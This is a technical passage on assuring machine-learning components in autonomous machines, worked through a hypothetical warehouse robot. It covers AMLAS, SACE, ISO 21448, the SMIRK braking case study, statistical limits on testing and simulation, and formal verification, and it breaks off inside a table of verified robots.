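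In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, though they write mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls. *Understanding* (2026), which relates Assurance 2.0 to the philosopher Elgin's theory of knowledge, lists ways of demonstrating that people understand a system among the parts that need more work. The robot's developers understand the brakes and the stop logic this well, but the detector's network is harder to understand, so they have to rely much more on records of its data and training and on tests of its behaviour.

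## Evidence about a machine-learning component

For the warehouse robot, these records and tests have to support the claim that the network detects people in the robot's path by the time they are 4 metres away, with a miss rate below a set limit. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for building that argument, in six stages that run alongside development. At the end of each stage, the developers fill in an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the details of their component.

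### The six stages of AMLAS

| Stage | Claim | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in the defined environment | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | The requirements written for the model are a valid development of the component's requirements | Model safety requirements; validation results |
| 3. Data | The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient | Data requirements and their justification; data generation log; validation results |
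| 4. Learning | The development of the model was sufficient | Model development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each safety requirement on inputs that played no part in its development | Verification log; verification results |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the machine and throughout its operation | Log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results |

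During scoping, engineers write down what the component must do for the machine to be safe, without mentioning machine learning or any metric. The component must report anyone in the robot's path by the time they are 4 metres away. If the laser scanner could stop the robot in time for someone walking towards it, the engineers could set a less demanding requirement for the component.

The engineers then translate this requirement into quantities they can measure on a model. "Report anyone" might become limits on the share of people the network misses and on how much larger than the person its outline may be. Robustness requirements list the variations under which these limits must hold, such as dim light or a crouching posture. The engineers can validate the requirements by asking experts to review them, or by simulating a robot whose detector barely meets them and checking whether the robot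 strikes anyone.

The data stage is the most distinctive part of AMLAS, because the training pictures define much of what the component should do, as a specification would. The developers write requirements for the data under four headings: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the robot, a relevance requirement might be that pictures are taken from the height of its camera. Completeness is harder to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Most developers won't have pictures of every combination, so they have to explain why the gaps don't matter. Accuracy depends on the people who label the data. In one study of eye disease, a model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by discussion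 instead of by majority vote. As an example of poor balance, the guidance cites a kidney-failure model trained on data from patients who were 93.6% male.

The developers need separate data for building the model, testing it during development and final verification. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They withhold this data from the developers, who could otherwise train the model on those particular pictures without fixing the general weakness. The data generation log records the decisions the team made in collecting and processing the data. The log can't rule out that an attacker corrupted the training set, so the robot's security evidence has to cover that possibility.

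In the learning stage, the team records in the development log why it chose the model type, settings and detection threshold. A careful log shows that the team made these choices deliberately, but tests are needed to establish that they worked. Engineers independent of the developers then verify the model by testing, mathematical proof or both.

At deployment, the engineers install the model in the machine, run it through realistic scenarios, and record the errors they expect and how the machine should respond to them. They also have the machine check the argument's assumptions during operation. For example, the robot could measure the light level and slow down when the hall is darker than any training picture. If the developers later retrain the network, they have to repeat this stage.

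AMLAS specifies what developers must argue but does not set an acceptable miss rate. That rate has to come from the safety analysis of the whole machine. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports applications of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

### SACE and the case for the whole machine

AMLAS assumes that the component's requirements are right. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes how to justify that assumption. York first issued SACE in 2022. Its top claim is that the machine is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. To support this claim, the developers argue that the machine is safe within its defined operating context and remains safe when it leaves that context. The robot could leave by rolling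 through an open loading door into the yard, or because a technician drives it to a repair bay by remote control.

Within the operating context, the developers must identify the hazardous scenarios and specify how the machine must behave to avoid them. SACE calls this specification the safe operating concept. The developers break it down tier by tier, from the robot to its subsystems and components, checking at each tier for new failures that the design introduces. At the lowest tier, this produces the requirement for the detector, which is where AMLAS begins. SACE also requires a separate argument that the list of hazardous scenarios is adequate. A reviewer of that argument should notice if the developers missed a scenario, such as the robot reversing.

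SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, because public attitudes to risk, ethics and law all affect it. It covers only the work done before deployment, and only a single machine, so a fleet of robots that coordinate their routes would need further arguments.

### Hazards without a fault: ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed brake circuit. But a detector can miss a person even when every part of it works as designed. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, addresses this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". In that standard, a functional insufficiency is a limit on what the system can do, such as a poor ability to recognise crouching people. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour, such as a worker in a dark jacket kneeling beside a dark crate.

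*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the process the standard prescribes. Developers identify risks and their triggering conditions, then test the system in the hazardous scenarios they know about. Next they explore its behaviour to find scenarios they had not thought of, and estimate how likely it is to meet further hazardous scenarios in use. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the function, for instance by making the robot travel more slowly in dark aisles. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, so it provides none of the security evidence.

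ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on artificial intelligence in safety-related functions of road vehicles. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), written while the document was still a draft, notes that its scope emphasises arguing safety in an assurance case. Developers who follow it handle a dataset much as they would handle a component under other standards. They set requirements for it, analyse how its flaws could contribute to a hazard, verify it and maintain it. The analysis of flaws usefully supplements AMLAS. For example, the robot's developers would ask what happens if the pictures contain nobody in a winter coat, and trace how that gap could lead to the robot striking someone. Both ISO documents apply to road vehicles, so the robot's maker can borrow their methods but can't claim to comply with them.

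### SMIRK, an open case from 2022

The best-known openly published AMLAS case is several years old and covers SMIRK, a function that brakes a simulated car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues, a group from Swedish research institutes and companies, built SMIRK and released the code, the safety case and 185 gigabytes of annotated images. They believed theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its developers, and they stated that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

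When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would reach in less than 4 seconds, a detection network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a guard checks whether the image resembles the training data, and simple rules check whether the result is physically plausible. If both checks pass, the car brakes at full force. The operational design domain was deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with the car travelling at up to 70 kilometres an hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

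The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake when no pedestrian was there, and the driver could do nothing about that. The requirements therefore limited both missed pedestrians and false detections.

The team generated the images by script. Eight human figures each moved through 616 scenarios at various speeds, angles and distances. Five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, each moved through 20. No figure appeared in more than one dataset. The detector was trained on images of a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes and a businessman. Engineers from a different company verified it on images of a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

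The guard is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because it learned from only the training images, it reconstructs unfamiliar objects badly, and SMIRK rejects any detection whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. The verification engineers measured the detector's performance with and without the guard.

| Requirement | Limit in the tests | Detector alone | Detector with guard |
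|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. The guard solved that problem by rejecting every plain shape, and the team concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. However, under the original requirement on runs of images, 99% of runs had to contain no more than one miss. With the guard, only 97.7% did, so SMIRK did not meet that original requirement, although it passed the test.

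The guard also rejected people, which raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were in images of the construction worker, probably because he looked unlike anyone in the training data. Each figure moved through the same scenarios, which implies that SMIRK missed him in about 8% of his images within 50 metres. That exceeds the 7% limit, which SMIRK meets on average. Borg and colleagues identified children as the most difficult group and showed that SMIRK met the limits for them, missing 0.81% within 50 metres. They also required SMIRK to recognise pedestrians regardless of appearance, and a reviewer could cite the construction worker results as a defeater of the claim that it does. Outsiders can find this problem only because the team published detailed results.

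The tests of the complete function did not reveal the weakness. The team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, so that every pair of conditions was covered. Four of the scenarios included the construction worker. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25, and it never braked for a plain shape. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios, once at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second, because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. Both counted as successes because the requirement was to start braking.

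Borg and colleagues also acknowledge that hardly anything varied in the simulated scenes except the clouds, so the detector saw few examples of objects other than pedestrians. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. They expect the data and deployment stages would change most for a real car. Even this small function needed all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes. The team offered the case as a starting point for research on wider operating domains, cases that change over time and the reuse of evidence.

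### From misses per picture to strikes per hour

SMIRK's requirements limit errors per image, but people on the road need a limit on how often cars hit them. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that developers generally can't measure this kind of risk directly on a model. They point out that mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 30 mph sign is less dangerous than mistaking it for a 70 mph sign, although both count as one error.

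The total number of misses can also mislead. SMIRK's detector alone missed 4,255 pedestrians in the verification images, but 4,045 of them were more than 80 metres away, outside the range it had to cover. When the team added the guard, total misses rose by 65%, but misses within 50 metres rose almost eighteenfold, so a developer who watched only the total would have badly underestimated the change. False detections can mislead too. SMIRK counted a detection as false if the network's box overlapped too little with the true one, so some distant children counted as false detections even though braking for them would have been right.

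For the warehouse robot, the developers could use this formula:

harmful strikes per hour = encounters per hour × chance of missing the person throughout an encounter × chance that nothing else prevents a harmful strike

Suppose the network has a recall of 98%, meaning it finds 98% of the people in the test pictures. The robot takes ten pictures a second, and a person walking towards it comes into view at 7 metres. The two approach each other at 3.1 metres per second, so the network gets about ten pictures before the person is 4 metres away. The robot brakes if the network detects the person in any of them.

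If misses are independent from picture to picture, a network with 98% recall per picture misses the person in all ten pictures about once in 100 quadrillion encounters. With the same recall, it misses one person in 50 throughout the encounter if all the misses come from workers in dark jackets, whom it never detects.

The rule for combining pictures also affects how often the system makes mistakes. SMIRK continues to reject any object that its guard has rejected once. If a similar guard had a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a person in each picture, independently of the other pictures, and the robot ignored anyone rejected in even one of the ten pictures, it would ignore about 18% of the people it met. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote over several pictures. If a detector is right 80% of the time, a vote over five pictures is right 94% of the time when the errors are independent,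 but still only 80% of the time when they always occur together.

SMIRK's figures show that its errors cluster. With the guard, SMIRK missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4% of five-image runs would have contained two or more. The actual figure was 2.3%, roughly six times as high.

Suppose 20 people an hour walk towards the robot, one in 100 of them fails to step aside, and the developers have set a limit of one harmful strike per million hours. To meet that limit, the robot can miss at most one person in 200,000 for an entire encounter. If it misses one in 50, it will strike somebody about every 250 hours.

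To close the gap, the developers have to use recorded sequences from Hall A to count misses per encounter instead of per picture, and sort the misses by distance and circumstance. They also have to measure how often people meet the robot and how often they step aside. Each figure becomes a claim that needs its own evidence, and some may change after deployment, for example if people come to trust the robot and stop stepping aside. Showing a miss rate as low as one in 200,000 takes far more encounters than most test sets contain.

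### Models that steer the machine directly

All of this assumes that the network has a limited job and that its developers control its training. In some newer machines, neither is true. An end-to-end model turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands. A foundation model is a large network that its supplier trained on very broad data for many purposes. Vision-language-action models combine the two approaches, taking in images and an instruction such as "take this pallet to bay 4" and producing movements. York designed AMLAS mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues say they address traditional components such as image classifiers, not generative models.

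If the robot's maker trains an end-to-end model on its own recordings, the data and learning stages can still work, because the maker knows what it recorded and how it trained the model. The scoping and requirements stages become much harder. The network's task is to drive safely, which is the requirement for the whole robot, so the engineers can't allocate a narrower requirement to it. The network need not output people's locations, and without that output an assessor can't count missed detections. When the robot turns left, the assessor can't tell whether it detected a person on the right or was following the aisle.

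If the maker instead adapts a purchased foundation model to detect people, it can still write a requirement for detection at 4 metres. It can describe its own additional training pictures but not the supplier's data, and the development log belongs to the supplier. Verification is also weaker, because the maker can't be sure the original training set didn't include its test pictures. A robot running on a purchased vision-language-action model has both sets of problems. Most of the argument then has to rest on the deployment stage: tests of the complete robot, checks on its surroundings and a safe response when something goes wrong.

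*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes restoring the missing component boundaries. This international research agenda draws on a seminar at Shonan in Japan, and its contributors include researchers from the University of Tokyo and the Japanese self-driving company TIER IV. It recommends that foundation models help to interpret a scene without directly controlling the machine. The model's output goes into an explicit description of objects, positions and movements, which other software can check. A contract for each interface states the conditions under which the output should be reliable. For a detected person, the output should include the supporting evidence, the location, the uncertainty and how long the information remains valid. The model should also be able to report "unknown". If a learned controller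 is driving, a monitor watches it and can hand control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

This would again let the robot's developers measure accuracy, by comparing the description with where people really were. But it largely avoids the problem of end-to-end control by asking developers to build a different kind of machine. The description can also be wrong. If the model leaves out a crouching worker, even correct planning software could steer the robot into that worker. Zheng and colleagues accept that perception errors carry over into these descriptions and list the descriptions' accuracy as an open research problem.

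### Reusable templates and the dispute over frontier AI cases

Other researchers are adapting the form of the safety case. Earlier templates for autonomous vehicles covered hazard analysis, safety monitors and sensors that use machine learning. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends these templates to generative models and to agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Its framework classifies claims by whether they assert a property, state a constraint or concern a capability. It also offers several kinds of argument, including comparison with an existing system, explanation of causes and estimation of risk. Evidence can include test results, field data, expert judgement and formal proof. The paper combines these claims, arguments and evidence into patterns for recurring problems, such as judging a system when there is no agreed correct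 answer, or keeping a case current when a supplier updates the model without notice.

A comparative argument could suit an end-to-end robot, because it needs no specification of what happens inside the network. The maker might claim that the robot causes no more harmful strikes than the forklift drivers it replaces. Lee and colleagues warn that such baselines were often never certified, so matching one may not be enough. The maker would also need to know both strike rates, and so would still have to relate test results to harm. Lee and colleagues' case study concerns software for evaluating government tenders, so it offers little evidence about how the templates would work on a machine that can injure people.

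Some safety engineers think that work on the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Feakins, Habli (who also co-wrote AMLAS) and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for these models mostly rest on an argument, made at the point of deployment, that tests found no dangerous behaviour. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made sound decisions throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds into it are only one step in the argument. They want frontier developers to identify hazards early, take them into account in training and keep the case up to date until the system is retired. They also criticise a published case for attaching evidence directly to a claim without an argument to connect them.

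The criticism also applies to a robot maker that buys a model, runs a robot on it in Hall A for a month and reports that the robot hit nobody. The comparison with engines has a weakness, though. An engine designer can usually predict what a thicker blade will do, but Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a large model's capabilities only after training it. They conclude that classical safety-case reasoning is not enough by itself for such systems, while Feakins and colleagues maintain that its lessons still apply.

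The disagreement matters less for robots than for general-purpose chatbots. A robot's developers know before training that it could strike someone, how fast it can travel and where people walk. They can therefore complete the hazard analysis and set speed and force limits at that stage, even if they learn only later which situations cause the model to make errors. Something outside the model must enforce those limits for them to hold whatever the model does.

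## What testing, simulation and mileage can prove

The robot in Hall A is allowed to miss a person for an entire encounter at most once in 200,000 encounters. A much worse robot could also complete thousands of encounters without a miss, so a clean record proves little unless it is very long.

### The rule of three

Suppose the robot misses an approaching person with probability *p*, and one approach has no influence on the next. The chance of *n* approaches without a miss is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. For 95% confidence, developers look for the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

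(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To support a claim of fewer than one missed person in 10,000 approaches, the robot needs to complete about 30,000 approaches without a miss. At 20 people an hour, that takes 1,500 hours. A claim of fewer than one in 200,000 takes about 600,000 approaches, or nearly three and a half years of continuous running.

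The 95% means that a robot exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in 20. It isn't the probability that this robot is within the limit. That probability also depends on what the assessors knew beforehand.

Good robots often fail such a test. One that misses people half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 approaches without a miss. Developers can't simply extend the test after a miss, because that raises the chance of passing a bad system above the stated 5%, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. A team that expects an occasional miss can design the test to allow one from the start, but it then needs about 47,000 approaches instead of 30,000. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) similarly proposes that regulators fix the acceptable failure probability publicly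 and in advance, and certify a system only if the upper bound on its failure probability stays below that level.

Robot researchers usually run far fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, describes one careful team that ran 50 hardware trials per task for each control policy and condition. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% if all 50 trials succeed, and as high as 13.9% after 20 successes in 20 trials. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) compares 10 safe landings out of 10 with 200 out of 200, for which the upper bounds on the failure rate are about 26% and 1.5%.

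### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

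Demonstrating safety takes less driving for more frequent events, with 3.9 million failure-free miles needed for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. But Kalra and Paddock find that the required mileage rises steeply once failures occur. If the cars really cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a company would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Mileage is therefore a poor way to establish a low death rate before release. It becomes more useful once large fleets are in service, since 2,500 cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in six months.

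ISO 21448 uses the same formula in an example about automatic emergency braking. The test distance is three divided by the acceptable rate of unintended braking, which the example derives from how often human drivers have rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental assessed ten ways to shorten this distance. They found significant shortcomings in all ten and concluded that none could fully replace road testing.

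One of the ten is to test redundant systems separately. Suppose the robot's maker adds a thermal camera with its own software, and the robot brakes if either system detects a person. If the two fail independently, a miss rate of one in 100 for each gives one in 10,000 for the pair. About 370 approaches without a miss would support that rate for each system. But if one in 50 of each system's misses has a cause that affects both, such as a pallet hiding the person, the pair misses about three people in 10,000. A test of 370 approaches would be unlikely to expose the shared cause.

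After a software change, developers may have to start counting test results from zero again, because the rule of three estimates a single fixed *p* and a retrained network has its own *p*. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* therefore accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the same software version. To reuse the old results, developers need a reason to believe that the new version is no worse.

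### Crediting what assessors knew before the test

The rule of three uses only the test results. Bayesian inference combines them with earlier evidence, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and assessors can rarely justify so much detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference instead. Assessors state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is below the engineering goal". The method then finds the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

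Let θ be the assessors' prior confidence that the robot meets its goal, *g* the goal and *p* the limit they want to demonstrate. After *n* clean trials, the confidence they can justify is

θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a robot that meets the goal barely meets it, and a robot that misses the goal is only slightly over the limit. Failures would soon expose a terrible robot, but one slightly over the limit is the hardest to tell from a good one.

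The table is based on an assumed goal 100 times stricter than the limit. The car figures come from Zhao and colleagues, and the robot figures were calculated with their formula.

| Method, for 95% confidence | Robot: at most one miss in 10,000 approaches | Car: death rate no higher than with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 30,000 clean approaches | 275 million miles without a death |
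| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 7,500 | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 52,000 | 476 million |

Strong earlier evidence reduces the testing needed by three quarters, and weak evidence increases it. The 90% is hard to justify, because assessors would need to be nearly sure, before road testing, that a car was 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple safety subsystems, which engineers can verify by conventional means, might justify such confidence. The detector's network alone could hardly do so. The method also requires much more driving when failures occur. After 43 deaths, it needs 79 billion miles to support a claim that would need about 5 billion under Kalra and Paddock's method.

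The same approach can estimate how much testing a new software version needs. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs 19 million, and if they are 80% confident, it needs 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed, because assessors had 90% confidence that the old version met the strict goal but believe only that the new one is probably no worse than the old.

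Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that details missing from failure records can make an assessment too optimistic. They consider a safety monitor that can err by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene. If assessors can defend only a minimum for the overall failure rate, one error of a known kind reduces their justified confidence to zero, and no amount of failure-free operation restores it. This is because a good monitor might almost never make that kind of error, so the error could mean the monitor is bad. If the log records only "failure", the calculation can't account for this, and confidence eventually recovers. To avoid the problem, assessors need a defensible minimum rate for each kind of error and logs that distinguish them.

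### Choosing scenarios and sampling rare failures

Developers can also stage difficult situations instead of waiting for them. In scenario-based testing, they divide the operational design domain into types of situation, such as a person stepping out from behind shelving, and run examples with particular speeds, distances and lighting. They often measure progress by coverage, the share of situations or combinations they have tested. But *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that even full coverage gives no estimate of the remaining risk, so it doesn't provide a sound rule for when to stop testing.

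Estimating the overall miss rate requires the miss rate in each type of situation and how often that type occurs in use. Suppose 95% of the people who approach the robot are easy to see, and it misses one in 100,000 of them. Another 4% wear dark jackets, and it misses one in 5,000 of those. The last 1% are crouching, and it misses one in 500. Overall, it misses about one person in 27,000. If winter raises the share in dark jackets to 40% and lowers the share who are easy to see to 59%, the same robot misses about one in 9,400 and no longer meets the claim of one in 10,000.

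Staged scenarios don't always find the most important faults. If developers test 100 types of situation equally, a type that makes up 0.1% of real use gets ten times as many tests as it would in random driving. But a type that makes up 20% of real use gets only a twentieth as many, so random driving is more likely to expose a fault there. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Developers could fix many such faults and barely improve safety.

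Importance sampling tests rare conditions more often than they occur, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose one approach in 1,000 involves a crouching person, but developers simulate 10,000 approaches and include a crouching person in half of them. Each crouching run is weighted by its real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the robot misses 50 crouching people and nobody else, the estimated miss rate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000. With ordinary random sampling, 10,000 runs would probably have produced no misses.

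The correction depends on knowing how often people actually crouch. If the true figure is one in 100, the miss rate is ten times higher. Developers can also overlook a dangerous condition and sample it too rarely to notice any failures. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its samples near the conditions where a robot succeeds half the time. This helps developers find where the robot starts to fail, but to calculate a failure rate from the results, they still need to know how often those conditions occur.

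### When a simulator counts as evidence

A simulator can run 30,000 approaches without putting anyone at risk, but the rule of three then gives a bound only for the simulated robot. Applying that bound to the physical robot requires a credibility argument, a reasoned case that the simulated results hold for the physical robot. Authorities that approve automated vehicles also ask for one.

For the warehouse robot, the developers would begin with the sensor models. They could photograph a scene in Hall A, recreate it in the simulator and run the detector on both images. Comparing the detections matters more than comparing the images by eye, because the network can still produce a different result from a simulated image that looks realistic. The developers also have to state the argument's scope, for instance dry floors and adults on foot, and exclude anything they haven't checked, such as glare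 from the loading door. Finally, they would compare complete simulated runs with the same manoeuvres on a test track and with operation in the hall.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example of the last comparison. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates agree to within 2 percentage points, but they get 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this only to 91%, because the simulator is inaccurate. After they improve the simulator, the simulated rate is 2.9% and the comparison meets the 95% target.

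This check works for near misses but not for rare failures. A tolerance of 2 percentage points is 4,000 times the robot's limit of one miss in 200,000. In 500 real approaches the robot would probably not miss anyone, so a simulator in which it could never miss anyone would appear to match perfectly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that testers also need evidence about the physical models and how well the simulator was built.

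Matching failure rates in simulation and the real world can hide problems, because the failures may have different causes. In the SMIRK simulations, every pedestrian had the same radar signature, so the simulations could not have shown whether the radar fails to detect children, however many were run.

### A robot arm tested in both worlds

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measured how much real testing a simulator can save. Their method, SureSim, runs some tests both on the real robot and in simulation, and uses the differences to correct a larger set of simulated results:

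estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the paired tests

If the robot averages 80% in simulation but scores 10 points lower in real tests than in the paired simulations, the estimate is 70%. The method also gives a confidence interval, which is wider when the differences between paired results vary more.

The team used a Franka Panda arm to pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. They scored partial successes as well as complete ones. One control policy was trained on 200 demonstrations with a toy tomato, and the other was π0, a foundation model fine-tuned on seven objects. Each analysis used 60 paired evaluations and hundreds or thousands of additional simulations.

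For the first policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points and reduced the number of hardware trials needed by over 25%. For π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. Without the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation did not reduce the number of hardware trials needed.

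These savings are useful for comparing robots, but a 16-point interval around an average score is far too wide to support a claim about rare injuries. More simulation can narrow it only so far, because the correction still depends on 60 pairs. The statistical guarantee also assumes all the objects come from the same population. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models existed, so the team took most of the simulated objects from a separate library and treated their 120 real objects as an approximation of the objects the robot would encounter.

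*CORE-RL* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the failure rate of learned control policies run in simulation. About 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. By the same formula, certifying a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 23,000 failure-free episodes.

### The assumptions that test programmes break

The rule of three requires independent trials, conditions that represent real use and a system that stays the same. Test programmes probably break the last requirement most often, because developers test partly to find faults and then fix them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues note that companies typically update automated vehicles while road testing continues. A mileage total can therefore combine many software versions, with only a small part driven on the version on sale.

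Independence rarely holds exactly. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share operators and equipment, and Salako and Muhammad call independence "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions by one vehicle. Dependence between trials can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose 30 workers each walk towards the robot 1,000 times, and whether it detects them depends mainly on their build and clothing. Even if the robot detects them every time, the 30,000 approaches involve only 30 different people, so it could still be unable to detect nearly 10% of workers. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes the same point about robots that handle unfamiliar objects, where the strength of the evidence depends on the number of objects rather than the number of trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference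 to such cases by including the chance that one failure follows another.

Unrepresentative conditions are harder to detect, because a test may show no failures only because it left out the difficult cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of conditions in use. Developers can correct for a known imbalance by weighting the results, as with the dark jackets, but weighting can't account for a condition that never appeared in the test, however many approaches they count.

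## Formal verification and runtime monitors as evidence

A test covers only the situations that arise during it. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a description of a system has some property in every situation the description allows. Suppose the warehouse robot's laser scanner sends a stop command just as the navigation software sends a command to speed up, and the robot executes whichever arrives last. Testers could run the robot for months before the command to speed up arrived second, but a verification tool that examines every possible sequence would find that case.

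The tool needs a description of the design that is exact enough to calculate with, which engineers call a model. In this section, "model" has this meaning, and "network" means the learned component.

### Three ways to prove a claim

In model checking, engineers describe the software as a set of states, such as "driving", "braking" and "stopped", with transitions between them. The tool works through every state the software can reach to check whether a required property holds. If the property fails, the tool usually outputs a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the failure. Model checking suits claims about order and logic, such as "after the scanner reports an obstacle, the robot never speeds up before it has stopped". But each added variable multiplies the number of states, and a tool that lists states one by one can't list every value of a continuous quantity such as speed.

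In theorem proving, engineers state a theorem, such as "at any speed up to 1.5 metres per second, the robot stops before it reaches the obstacle", and a program called a proof assistant checks each step of the proof. One proof can cover infinitely many speeds without listing them, but finding it may take an expert.

Probabilistic model checking attaches a probability to each transition and calculates how likely an outcome is. Given the scanner's failure rate and the share of failures its self-test catches, the tool can calculate the chance that the robot drives with a dead scanner at some point in a year. This supports claims about rates if the input probabilities are right.

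### From a written requirement to a result in the case

Engineers mostly write requirements in English, while verification tools need formulas. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, connect the two and put the results into the assurance case. They start from a model in RoboChart, a language for robot software whose state diagrams have an exact mathematical meaning. The process has four steps:

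1. An engineer rewrites each requirement using one of nine sentence templates, such as "When A occurs, B shall also be seen".
2. Software turns the sentence into a formula.
3. One of three tools checks the formula against the model: the model checker FDR, the probabilistic model checker PRISM or the proof assistant Isabelle.
4. Software places the result under the claim it supports, replacing any earlier result. For Isabelle, engineers still do this by hand.

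The templates save engineers from writing difficult formulas, but a formula can require less than the English sentence suggests. For example, a robot searching for dangerous gas must drop a flag when it finds some. Under the template above, nothing except further detections may happen between a detection and the flag. A robot that froze after detecting gas would pass, because it would do nothing forbidden. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of formula doesn't guarantee that the required event ever happens. Another of their templates sets a deadline, which a frozen robot would miss. The warehouse robot's developers would need that template for the brakes.

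They tried the method on four machines.

| Machine | Properties | Tool | Size of the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail-delivery robot | Limits on running out of charge; at least one way to avoid getting stuck | PRISM | 8 states, 11 transitions |
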